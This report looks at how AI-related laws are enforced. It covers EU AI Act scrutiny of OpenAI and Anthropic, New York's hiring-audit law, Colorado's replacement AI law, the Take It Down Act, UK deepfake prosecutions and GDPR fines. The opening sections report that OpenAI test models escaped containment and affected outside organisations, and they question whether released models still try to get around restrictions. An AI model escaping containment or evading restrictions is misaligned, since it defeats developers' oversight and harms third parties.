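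On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. By then, fifteen weeks had passed since the first requests.

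### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The AI Act generally exempts research and testing that a company does before it releases a model. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) think the exemption means the Commission has no authority over the incidents. The New York Times also described the OpenAI case as a murky area for enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

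Virkkunen disagrees, and on 9 October she called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this reading, the Commission would examine whether the company had properly considered what its model might do, rather than punish the test itself.

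The Commission has at least two good arguments. First, some of the Act's duties clearly begin before release, since a company has to notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. Second, an exemption for testing before release is a poor fit for a model that is already on the market. The Next Web reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship, and that developers were comparing it with its rivals on a public leaderboard that month. The second argument would not help with a model that only the company's own staff had used.

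OpenAI and Anthropic also have arguments against being fined. The OpenAI incident took place when the duties were already in force but before the Commission could impose fines, so the company may dispute whether the new powers apply retroactively. Both companies also disclosed these incidents themselves. If disclosing test findings leads straight to a fine, the next company may test less thoroughly or say less about the results.

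Still, the lawyers' reading would leave a large gap in the Act. A model's dangerous abilities exist before it goes on sale, and in these cases the victims were outside organisations that had not agreed to be part of a test. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the market also has no effect if the model runs only on the company's own computers. The EU's courts would have to settle the question, probably only after the Commission takes a formal decision and one of the companies appeals.

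### Keep talking, or evaluate and fine?

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* makes the case for talking with developers before using formal powers. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code of practice. Through these talks, the office can check how they are following the code, answer their questions and get them to improve. It can still use its formal powers if this is not enough. The approach suits a small office that has to get much of its information from the companies it supervises. It also rewards cooperation, because the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send more requests to developers that have not signed, such as Meta.

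A group of think tanks, researchers and members of the European Parliament want the office to move faster. Their open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, calls for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their most persuasive argument is that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, because many of the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Voss has also complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like. Before the powers began, Christoph warned that companies would conclude the office did not want a confrontation if the dialogues produced only vague assurances.

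The events of 2026 mostly support the critics. The office had been in dialogue with developers for almost a year when the OpenAI models escaped. Either it did not know that the containment was weak, or it could not get it fixed. It also judged the documents it received voluntarily to be inadequate. But it had no power to insist on anything before August, and it used its power to ask questions almost immediately.

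Fines would be a risky next step while the scope of the research exemption is unsettled. If the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic and then lost in court, the ruling would show every developer where the Act stops applying. An evaluation is safer because the office can start one without proving a breach. It only has to show that the information it has is insufficient, and it can borrow experts from the panel. Testing the models already on sale could show whether they still try to get around restrictions, though not exactly how the companies' containment failed. An evaluation would also be a better test of whether the office has enough people than any published headcount.

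## What happened after American AI laws on hiring, discrimination and deepfakes took effect?

New York City, Colorado and the US Congress each assigned a new AI law to an existing enforcer, so none of them had to set up an equivalent of the EU's AI Office first. There has still been little enforcement. New York's law on hiring tools has applied since July 2023, and state auditors found that the city's system for enforcing it did not work. Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination before any of its duties began. Under the federal law on intimate images, prosecutors have sent a man to prison, but by early December 2026 the agency that supervises platforms had apparently not announced any cases against them.

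### What New York asks of employers

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in New York City. The City Council passed it in November 2021. Enforcement was due to begin on 1 January 2023, but the city postponed it to 15 April, as Hogan Lovells records, and then to 5 July. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency in charge, spent that time writing the detailed rules.

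Under New York City's AI hiring law, an employer can use a hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

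The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, which is the share of that group the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can still comply with it, although the figure might create legal problems under other laws.

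### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute checked in autumn 2023 how many employers had posted anything. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites and recruitment pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They drew the employers at random from a list mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

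The students found audits from 18 of the employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Some of the companies had no New York vacancies at the time, but about the same share of the 267 that did, 14 companies, had posted an audit. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

These numbers may not mean that companies are widely disobeying the law, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other considerations. Two companies can therefore use identical software while only one of them needs an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision.

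A company with no audit on its website might not use hiring software at all. It might also believe, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't apply to the software it uses, be unaware of the law, or have paid for an audit and withheld the results. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the companies that comply but not the ones that break the law. When the researchers and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

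One company replied that it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs because of the law. Local Law 144 may therefore have changed some employers' behaviour without producing any audits.

Some employers also appear to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups, but could not find out why. It is unclear from the interviews how common this is, but they are a good reason not to treat the published audits as typical.

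The published audits were also missing a fifth of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups, because the city lets employers leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

An employer with a poor audit result has a reason not to disclose it, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it in a discrimination case. The fine for a single violation that lasts all year could reach $547,500, which is more than the $365,000 that the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid in 2023 to settle the first federal case over algorithmic hiring bias. But an employer would compare the risk of a lawsuit with the fine it expected to pay, which in New York was close to nothing.

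### Why so few people complained

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. To complain, a job seeker has to know that software helped reject them, that the law covers the software, and that the employer failed to publish an audit or give notice. Most rejected applicants know only that they didn't get the job. The notice is supposed to tell them about the tool, so when an employer ignores the law completely, applicants don't get the main clue that it broke the law.

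The Cornell and Data & Society researchers knew of no complaints when they published their study. A year later, the department's commissioner told the City Council that the department had still not received a significant number (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

Anyone who did try to complain might have failed. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaint line. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

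The department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff also reviewed those companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the bias auditors' independence, data and methods. Some companies may have had more than one of these problems, and nobody has fully investigated them, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few close calls. The department generally didn't follow its written procedure for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

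All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The department therefore missed most of the potential problems even among companies that had tried to comply, and it could not have caught a company that had published nothing.

Mayuga said the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for the job. She described its approach as "education-first". Her point about expertise and resources is a fair complaint about how the city passed the law, but it does not explain the misdirected phone calls.

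It is less clear how far the department could have investigated without a complaint. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the state auditors, according to Timko and Schmidt, concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The auditors are probably right at least about public information, since the department did not need permission to read 32 websites. If a company has posted nothing, it is harder to find out whether it uses a hiring tool, because someone has to get the answer from the company.

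### The city's reply and a new commissioner

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints from start to finish, and ask companies to demonstrate their tools.

The agency refused to carry out the most important recommendations, which were to research why so few people complained, set up another way to find violations, and investigate all the problems the state auditors had identified. A better phone line helps only people who already suspect that a tool rejected them. Because the agency has barely looked for violations, its not having seen them is weak evidence that they are rare.

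DLA Piper told employers to expect stricter enforcement after the audit, as did Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits. The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer and competition regulator. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) reported in May that the department had 409 staff and permission to employ 561, the most in its history. He also listed actions involving about a dozen companies, over matters such as delivery workers' pay and hidden fees, but none concerned a hiring tool.

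That was only five months after the audit came out, and there have since been signs of more interest in AI. In October Levine set out a strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A month later, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools, and reported that the department now had a research and analytics division for complex investigations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

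It is now harder for the department to blame a lack of staff. But Levine told the council that the first new posts would go to implementing major new laws, and Local Law 144 is an old law that has produced few complaints.

### Colorado: two years of delay, then a different law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was much more ambitious than New York's law. It covered "high-risk" AI used in important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, education and health care. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and carry out annual impact assessments. People affected by a decision would have had the right to correct their data and to appeal.

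None of this ever applied. Lowenstein Sandler gives the successive dates:

| When | What happened | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signed the AI Act | February 2026 |
| 2025 special session | The legislature postponed it | 30 June 2026 |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 |

Polis had reservations about the Act when he signed it, and he asked legislators to revise it in 2025, before it took effect. They couldn't agree on changes in the regular session, and in a special session that year they agreed only to delay the Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). A working group that included legislators and staff from the offices of the governor and the attorney general then tried to reach an agreement.

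Companies objected to the cost of Colorado's AI Act. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry expected firms to avoid doing business in the state. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the Act in court, and the US Department of Justice joined the challenge. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge put enforcement on hold, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company. Colorado enacted a new law 17 days later.

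The law that replaced Colorado's AI Act dropped the duty of care and the annual assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, and requires companies to keep records and tell people about the tools. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), described the change as a repeal of significant portions of the Act and a further delay.

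Colorado delayed its law, then removed its central duty, so a company that spent 2025 preparing impact assessments for Colorado did work that the state will not require. The EU's postponement looks milder because it moved the dates but kept most of the duties.

The new law fixes one weakness of New York's. If a tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the employer must describe the tool's role within 30 days of the decision, according to CFO Dive. That would give a rejected applicant a basis for a complaint. But an employer that decides its tool had no material influence will presumably send nothing, leaving the applicant no better informed than one in New York.

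xAI's lawsuit could still delay the January date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general also has to write rules. LawFuel reported that enforcement depended on those rules and that a court order was holding them up at the time. Companies could therefore owe the duties on 1 January 2027 but face no realistic prospect of a penalty for some time afterwards. The attorney general's office has not yet had any duties it could enforce against companies, and if the January date holds, the first will begin two years and seven months after Polis signed the original Act.

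### The Take It Down Act

The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of people without their consent. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and the criminal part took effect immediately. Platforms had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal, according to the National Law Review. They must now take down a reported image and any copies within 48 hours.

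The criminal part of the Take It Down Act led to a prison sentence less than sixteen months after enactment. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler, who was sentenced to 15 years in September 2026, was the first person sentenced under the Act. His crimes also included threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for publishing a deepfake alone. Prosecutors could use the offence from the first day, whereas Britain's section 138 could not be used for 232 days.

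The FTC enforces platforms' duties under the Take It Down Act. Shortly before those duties took effect, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. On 19 May 2026 it opened a website where victims can report platforms that don't comply with the Act (FTC (2026)). The next day it announced warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools.

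In the letters, the FTC threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation but stated that the letters were not "a formal determination" that anyone had broken the law. The FTC also said in May that it was investigating violations, but by early December it had apparently announced no cases or penalties. Unless it had sent confidential demands for information, the enforcement lag for platforms was already more than 560 days. Congress chose to delay the platform rules for the first year of that period, and the remaining six and a half months are too short to conclude that the FTC is failing.

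The letters also show that this part of the Act can do little about nudify tools. The FTC accused the companies of having no process for removal requests. A company could comply by adding a form and deleting images on request, while its customers kept making new ones. Ofcom's fine against Itai Tech over missing age checks had the same weakness. The EU's ban, by contrast, targets the tools themselves.

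For images on ordinary platforms, relying on complaints makes much more sense here than in New York. A victim who finds an image knows where it is and when they asked for its removal. If it is still there after 48 hours, a screenshot may be enough to show the breach. The FTC recommends that platforms give each request a tracking number, which would leave a record for investigators. If a court treated each ignored request as a separate violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 of them could owe up to $53 million in fines.

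### An existing enforcer is not enough

| Law | Passed | Duties began | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | November 2021 | July 2023 | Rare, according to state auditors in 2025 |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | Never; replacement due January 2027 | None possible |
| Take It Down Act, criminal part | May 2025 | May 2025 | First prison sentence in September 2026 |
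| Take It Down Act, platforms | May 2025 | May 2026 | Warning letters, no announced penalty |

All three laws relied on existing enforcers, which avoided the wait for a new regulator, but those enforcers already had plenty of other work. New York's department had never wanted responsibility for the subject and did little to enforce its law. The FTC has been far more active, partly because its chairman has made the Act a public priority, though a future chairman might not.

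The laws differ most in how easily an outsider can recognise a breach. The victim or FTC staff can check whether an intimate image is still online after 48 hours. A missing bias audit doesn't by itself show that an employer broke the law. Investigators in New York's department would still have to establish whether each employer uses a tool and how much weight it carries, so more staff would help only to a limited extent.

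*Null Compliance* proposes covering every tool that scores or ranks candidates, however the employer claims to use it, and collecting all the audits in one public place. That would remove employers' easiest excuse for not complying, but the city would still need to know which employers had bought the tools. The vendors have that information, but many are outside New York, beyond the city's authority, so a rule making them disclose their customers would probably have to come from a state legislature or Congress. Colorado's experience suggests that the industry would fight such a rule.

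## Can the police enforce the new offences on AI-generated images?

Police in England and Wales can charge someone who makes a sexual deepfake, but their record on similar offences is poor. About one in 20 of the intimate-image offences they recorded between July 2021 and February 2026 led to a charge, according to Jones's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, a study for the domestic abuse charity Refuge. In more than half of the cases, officers had identified a suspect but charged nobody.

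Section 138 made it a crime to create or request a deepfake of an adult. By early December 2026, ten months after it took effect, the press had apparently reported no charges under it.

### From a complaint to a charge

A case begins when a victim reports an image and an officer recognises it as a crime. Officers don't always recognise the crime. Threatening to share an intimate image has been an offence since 2021, but Jones reports that police told some women they could act only once someone had shared the images. Since 25 February 2026, victims have been able to report abuse through a website from the National Police Chiefs' Council (*New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse*, 2026).

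The police then have to find out who made the image. The victim may already suspect a former partner or a classmate. If the image came from an anonymous account, investigators need the platform's records, and Ronson and Grewal list the most useful ones: user identifiers, prompt histories and IP addresses, which identify internet connections. An IP address may lead only to a household, so officers still have to work out which person there made the image.

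American companies hold many of these records. British officers can't search a server in California, so they have to ask the company to cooperate or go through slower legal channels between governments. If someone makes a deepfake with software on their own computer, no platform has a record of it. If they never share it, the victim will probably never find out.

Officers look for evidence on the suspect's phone or laptop, such as the original photograph, the finished image or an account with an AI service. Prosecutors must prove that the suspect intentionally made or requested the image, that the victim did not consent, and that the suspect did not reasonably believe the victim had consented. They don't have to prove a motive, so a suspect who says he made the image as a joke can still be guilty.

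### How long the police have

Only magistrates can try the section 138 offences, according to Bailie's *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. Prosecutors normally have to start such cases within six months of the offence, which would have prevented many deepfake prosecutions.

Parliament therefore wrote a special rule into section 138. According to the note to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, prosecutors must start a case within six months of learning of sufficient evidence and within three years of the offence.

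Suppose a man makes a deepfake of a colleague on 1 March 2026 and she finds it that October. Under the normal rule, it would be too late to charge him. Under section 138, the police can seize his phone in November and wait until June 2027 for the results. If the prosecutor receives sufficient evidence on 1 July, the deadline for charging him is the end of that December. But if she finds the image in 2030, nobody can prosecute him for making it.

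The longer limit matters because phones can wait a long time for examination. Around 2020, 32 forces had 12,122 devices waiting, and those that could estimate the time needed to clear them said three months to more than a year, the Jersey Evening Post reported. *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics in their investigations*, a December 2022 report by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, found a national backlog of over 25,000 devices. The average was about 380 devices per force in the earlier count and 580 in the later one, if the later one covered all 43 forces.

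The inspectorate also found police who did not understand what digital forensics meant. Some victims and witnesses were without their phones for "many months", according to The Record's *British police ‘overwhelmed and ineffective’ at digital forensics, inspectorate report finds*. The backlog may have changed a lot since 2022, but the demand remains. About 90% of all cases in England and Wales have a digital element, according to the University of Exeter's *“Ineffective” organisation of police digital forensics slowing down investigations*. The Exeter study of 35 forces found that a scoring tool many of them used to prioritise cases had created extra work that slowed them down.

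Deepfake cases therefore compete with murders and frauds for the same examiners, and an offence that only magistrates can try will probably not get priority. A year's delay would still leave time to bring a charge within the three-year limit, but it would be hard on the victim, who has to keep supporting the case.

The shorter limit also applied to the less serious offences of sharing and taking intimate images. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, extends that limit, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. But in July, the main part of the schedule on intimate photographs in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still had no start date, so the old limit may still have applied to some of these offences.

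### Why so few cases lead to a charge

Refuge asked all 43 police forces in England and Wales for their figures on intimate-image offences, and 25 provided enough detail to analyse. The Metropolitan Police, which covers most of London, was not among them. The 25 forces recorded 21,905 such offences between July 2021 and February 2026.

| Outcome | Offences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or summons | 1,047 | 4.8% |
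| Known suspect, but the victim withdrew or could not continue | 6,848 | 31.3% |
| Known suspect and a willing victim, but problems with evidence | 5,417 | 24.7% |
| Everything else, including unknown suspects and open cases | 8,593 | 39.2% |

Even when the police had a suspect, they brought charges only about 8% of the time. Other obstacles therefore matter more than the culprit's anonymity in this type of crime.

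Victims withdraw for many reasons, including fear of the suspect and the thought of several officers looking at the images. Jones also blames the way police treat victims. Officers told some of the women Refuge has supported that they "should not have shared the images in the first place". This problem may be smaller for AI images, because the victim of a deepfake made from a graduation photograph did not share the intimate image.

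Police could avoid some of the evidence problems. Refuge's staff describe officers who took the victim's phone instead of the suspect's, or invited the suspect to a voluntary interview, which gave him time to delete files. In other cases, police returned a suspect's device with the images still on it. These accounts come from women who sought a charity's help and may not be typical, but they are consistent with the large number of cases that failed because of problems with evidence.

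The number of charges has barely changed as reports have risen. The 25 forces recorded 4,058 offences in the year to June 2022 and charged 236 people. Three years later they recorded 5,151 offences and charged 233. Some of the additional reports may have been weaker cases, but charges could also have stayed flat because the police had a fixed number of trained officers and examiners, all of whom were already busy.

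Charge rates also vary widely between forces. Cheshire charged 10.4% of its recorded offences, Norfolk 8.4%, Greater Manchester 3.6% and Devon and Cornwall 3.0%. If all 25 forces had matched Cheshire's rate, there would have been about 2,270 charges instead of 1,047. Forces may record crimes differently, which may explain part of the gap, but they all apply the same law, so better police work could probably produce many more charges without a new Act.

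These totals cover real photographs as well as deepfakes. When a parliamentarian asked in December 2025 how many reports of sexual deepfakes the police had recorded, the Home Office pointed to official figures on threats to share intimate images in general. Without a separate count, it will be hard to tell whether section 138 is working.

### What happened to an earlier new offence

The offence of threatening to share an intimate image, created in 2021, is a useful precedent for section 138. Figures from Greater Manchester Police show how one large force has used the 2021 offence.

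| Period | Recorded threats | Charges | Charge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to June 2022 | 98 | 1 | 1.0% |
| July 2022 to June 2023 | 125 | 3 | 2.4% |
| July 2023 to June 2024 | 129 | 4 | 3.1% |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 193 | 9 | 4.7% |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |

The numbers are small, and some of the most recent cases were probably still open. But the charge rate rose for four years, which suggests that officers needed time to learn how to use the offence. If charges under section 138 follow the same pattern, there will be very few in the first year and only a modest number by 2030.

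Recorded offences can rise much faster than charges. Police recorded 209,079 sexual offences in the year to March 2025, 11% more than the year before. According to End Violence Against Women's *Latest data shows image based abuse and cyberflashing are behind increase* (2025), over half of the increase, about 13,000 offences, came from two new offences in the Online Safety Act. One is sharing or threatening to share intimate images, and the other is cyberflashing, which means sending someone unwanted sexual images. A government can truthfully cite thousands of recorded crimes as a sign that a new law is in use, even if hardly anyone goes to court.

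### The first ten months of section 138

Most of the Grok images that caused the scandal date from before section 138 came into force, so the police had to investigate whether anybody had shared them illegally. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reported in September that the police had failed to identify or prosecute a suspect in several cases, including that of Jess Davies. Some users were anonymous or abroad, and victims said that X had not answered requests for information.

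Police have made at least one arrest in a deepfake case. Mamrov (2026), in *В Британии расследуют распространение ИИ-порно с участием политиков*, relayed a Daily Mail story that police had arrested a man in an investigation into sexual deepfakes of Nadine Dorries, a former culture secretary. Thames Valley Police were investigating AI videos of other politicians and celebrities at the time. This report is second-hand, and it is unclear which offence police suspected the man of.

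The lack of reported charges is weak evidence that the police are ignoring section 138. Newspapers rarely cover cases in magistrates' courts unless someone famous is involved, and ten months is a short time for a case that depends on a phone examination.

Australia's first case under its 2024 federal law on adult deepfakes took 20 months from the last offence to the sentence, even with a guilty plea. A law student, 18 at the time, altered a teenage girl's graduation photograph and spread sexual images of her through several accounts on X. He committed the offences between October 2024 and February 2025, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and read an apology in court that September, according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.' A 19-year-old's powerful words* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reported that he avoided immediate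 jail when the court sentenced him in October.

### Child abuse images

Police have better leads when an AI image shows a child. American companies must report suspected child abuse images they find on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police. According to *grok*, a series of posts by Masnick and Bode on the technology site Techdirt, several people have been arrested for using Grok to make such images, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. X therefore has records that can help identify a Grok user. Women in Britain reported that X had not answered requests about images of adults, which it has no similar duty to report.

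NCMEC and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation publish counts of AI-related material, but these are not counts of criminal cases, because several reports can concern the same picture and one offender can produce thousands of pictures. A report that lacks an account name or an IP address may give investigators no leads. AI images may also lead officers to spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist, or to assume that a real victim is artificial.

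The police were already busy with child sexual abuse crimes. VKPP, a police research programme, found in its *National Analysis of Police Recorded Child Sexual Abuse and Exploitation Crimes Report* that recorded offences rose by 6% in England and Wales in 2024, and that 42% of them took place online. VKPP later revised the report because of an anomaly, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The report also cites estimates that only about one in ten of these offences is reported.

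British law already banned indecent images of children, but not AI models optimised to produce them. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the models as "not currently illegal". The Act creates an offence to cover them, but in August 2026 its section on child abuse image-generators still needed a minister's signature to come into force. A similar offence in the same Act, for tools that make intimate images of adults, took effect on 29 June.

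### South Korea's broader offences

South Korea has gone much further than Britain in prosecuting individuals. After sexual deepfakes spread through its schools in 2024, police made hundreds of arrests, many of teenagers, and the legislature toughened the law. The maximum prison sentence is now seven years for making a sexual deepfake and three for possessing, buying, saving or watching one, according to Bailie. In England, the maximum a magistrates' court can impose for making one is less than a year.

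South Korea's offence of possessing or watching a deepfake makes police work easier. If one anonymous member of a group chat posts deepfakes and 50 others save them, English police have to find the person who made or shared the images. Korean police can also charge the 50 who saved them, and a file on a phone is good evidence. The threat of a charge may persuade some of them to identify the maker.

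But a teenager who opens a picture sent by a classmate can also become a suspect under such a law. The arrests show that police can find many suspects when a government makes deepfakes a priority. They don't show how many suspects were convicted, or whether the penalties, police effort or public anger mattered most.

### Would it be better to go after the tools?

The police have to investigate users one by one, but a single company's tool can serve millions of them. Ronson and Grewal therefore want rules that restrict harmful functions in the tools themselves, as well as criminal penalties for users. *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, finds that the police response has not kept pace with the threat and that policing alone could never solve the problem.

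Britain has partly followed this advice. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, with up to three years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person would consider the tool to be for that use, but they don't have to prove what the developer intended. A developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool without the victim's consent. A director who agreed to the crime or knowingly ignored it can also be guilty.

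This offence came into force 61 days after Royal Assent, about a quarter of the time section 138 took. The Home Office's guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), appeared on 15 October, when the offence had been in force for 108 days.

The offence fits an app that advertises "undressing" better than it fits a general chatbot such as Grok, which has many other uses. A court might decide that a reasonable person would not consider Grok a tool for making intimate images, even if thousands of people have used it for that. The offence covers acts committed abroad by British nationals and companies formed under British law, so many foreign developers may fall outside it. Ofcom also has difficulty collecting fines from overseas sites.

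The final text of the Act also requires platforms to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours and prevent people from uploading it again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). For most victims this probably helps more than a prosecution, because it limits the harm within days and doesn't depend on finding the culprit.

Victims can also sue. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, said in June 2026 that she was suing xAI over fake bikini pictures of her that someone had made with Grok (Deccan Chronicle, *UK Lawmaker Says She Is Suing Elon Musk's Company*, 2026). A win could change what AI companies allow, but few victims can afford to sue a company that size.

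There are still good reasons to prosecute individuals. Platforms' duties on illegal content depend on the criminal law, which determines which images are illegal. A conviction can also give a victim things that Ofcom cannot. In the Australian case, the victim told the man in court that her face and identity "were never yours to take". Under section 138, a court can also take away the image and the phone or laptop that contains it, which would prevent police from handing them back to the offender.

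The argument from deterrence is weaker, but it still has some force. In *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'*, Penman (2026) questions how well the police can enforce the offence when so much online activity is anonymous. A charge rate of 5% will not deter a stranger using a false name in another country, but it may deter a student, teacher or office worker, who would be easy to identify and could lose a career over a conviction. Many people who joined the Grok trend apparently thought it was harmless fun, and some would probably have stopped if they had known it was a crime.

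The most useful new duty on platforms may be a legal deadline for giving the police a user's account details, with a fine for missing it. This would deal with the problem that victims of the Grok images described. Ronson and Grewal call for "clear disclosure obligations" of this kind. The duty would not help with images made privately on a home computer, or with the thousands of cases that fail after the police have found a suspect.

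## Does enforcement catch up later, and when has it come quickly?

A regulator that starts slowly may only need time to hire staff and learn which cases it can win. EU data protection law is a good test of this, because it has applied for eight years and covers many of the companies that now build AI. Fines did catch up in Ireland, where the regulator imposed less than €1 million in the law's first three years and more than €4 billion in the next five. But its large cases still take years, and companies have paid only about 0.5% of the fines. Other authorities have acted against AI companies within days, one of them under the same law.

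### Eight years of data protection cases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations can do with personal data, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. It has applied since 25 May 2018, two years after the EU published it. When a case crosses borders, the regulator in the country of the company's EU headquarters leads it. Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and Twitter (now X) all had theirs in Ireland, so most of the biggest cases went to the Data Protection Commission in Dublin.

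The Irish regulator imposed its first fine on 7 April 2020, 683 days after the duties began. It fined Tusla, the state's child and family agency, €75,000. That December it fined a technology company for the first time, ordering Twitter to pay €450,000. The law allowed faster enforcement. France fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after the duties began. It could take the case because Google's Irish office did not yet control the data processing in question.

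By 2021 the Irish delays were a political issue. That March, the European Parliament complained in a resolution, *Commission evaluation report on the implementation of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), that cases sent to Ireland in 2018 had not even reached a draft decision. Authorities in 21 of the 31 countries applying the GDPR had also said they lacked the resources to do their job. Two months later, Parliament voted by 541 to 1, with 151 abstentions, to ask the Commission to take legal action against Ireland, according to noyb's *European Parliament calls on Commission to open infringement proceedings against Ireland* (2021). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved.

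The very large fines began that August. The amounts come from *Fines*, the Data Protection Commission's public list of its decisions. Most of the start dates below come from the inquiry numbers, which include a year and a month.

| Company and subject | Opened | Decided | Months | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, data breach | January 2019 | December 2020 | 23 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, transparency | December 2018 | August 2021 | 32 | €225 million |
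| Meta, leaked dataset | April 2021 | November 2022 | 19 | €265 million |
| Meta, transfers to the US | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok, children's data | September 2021 | September 2023 | 24 | €345 million |
| Meta, 2018 data breach | October 2018 | December 2024 | 74 | €251 million |
| TikTok, transfers to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | 43 | €530 million |
| Google, location data | February 2020 | September 2026 | 79 | €403 million |

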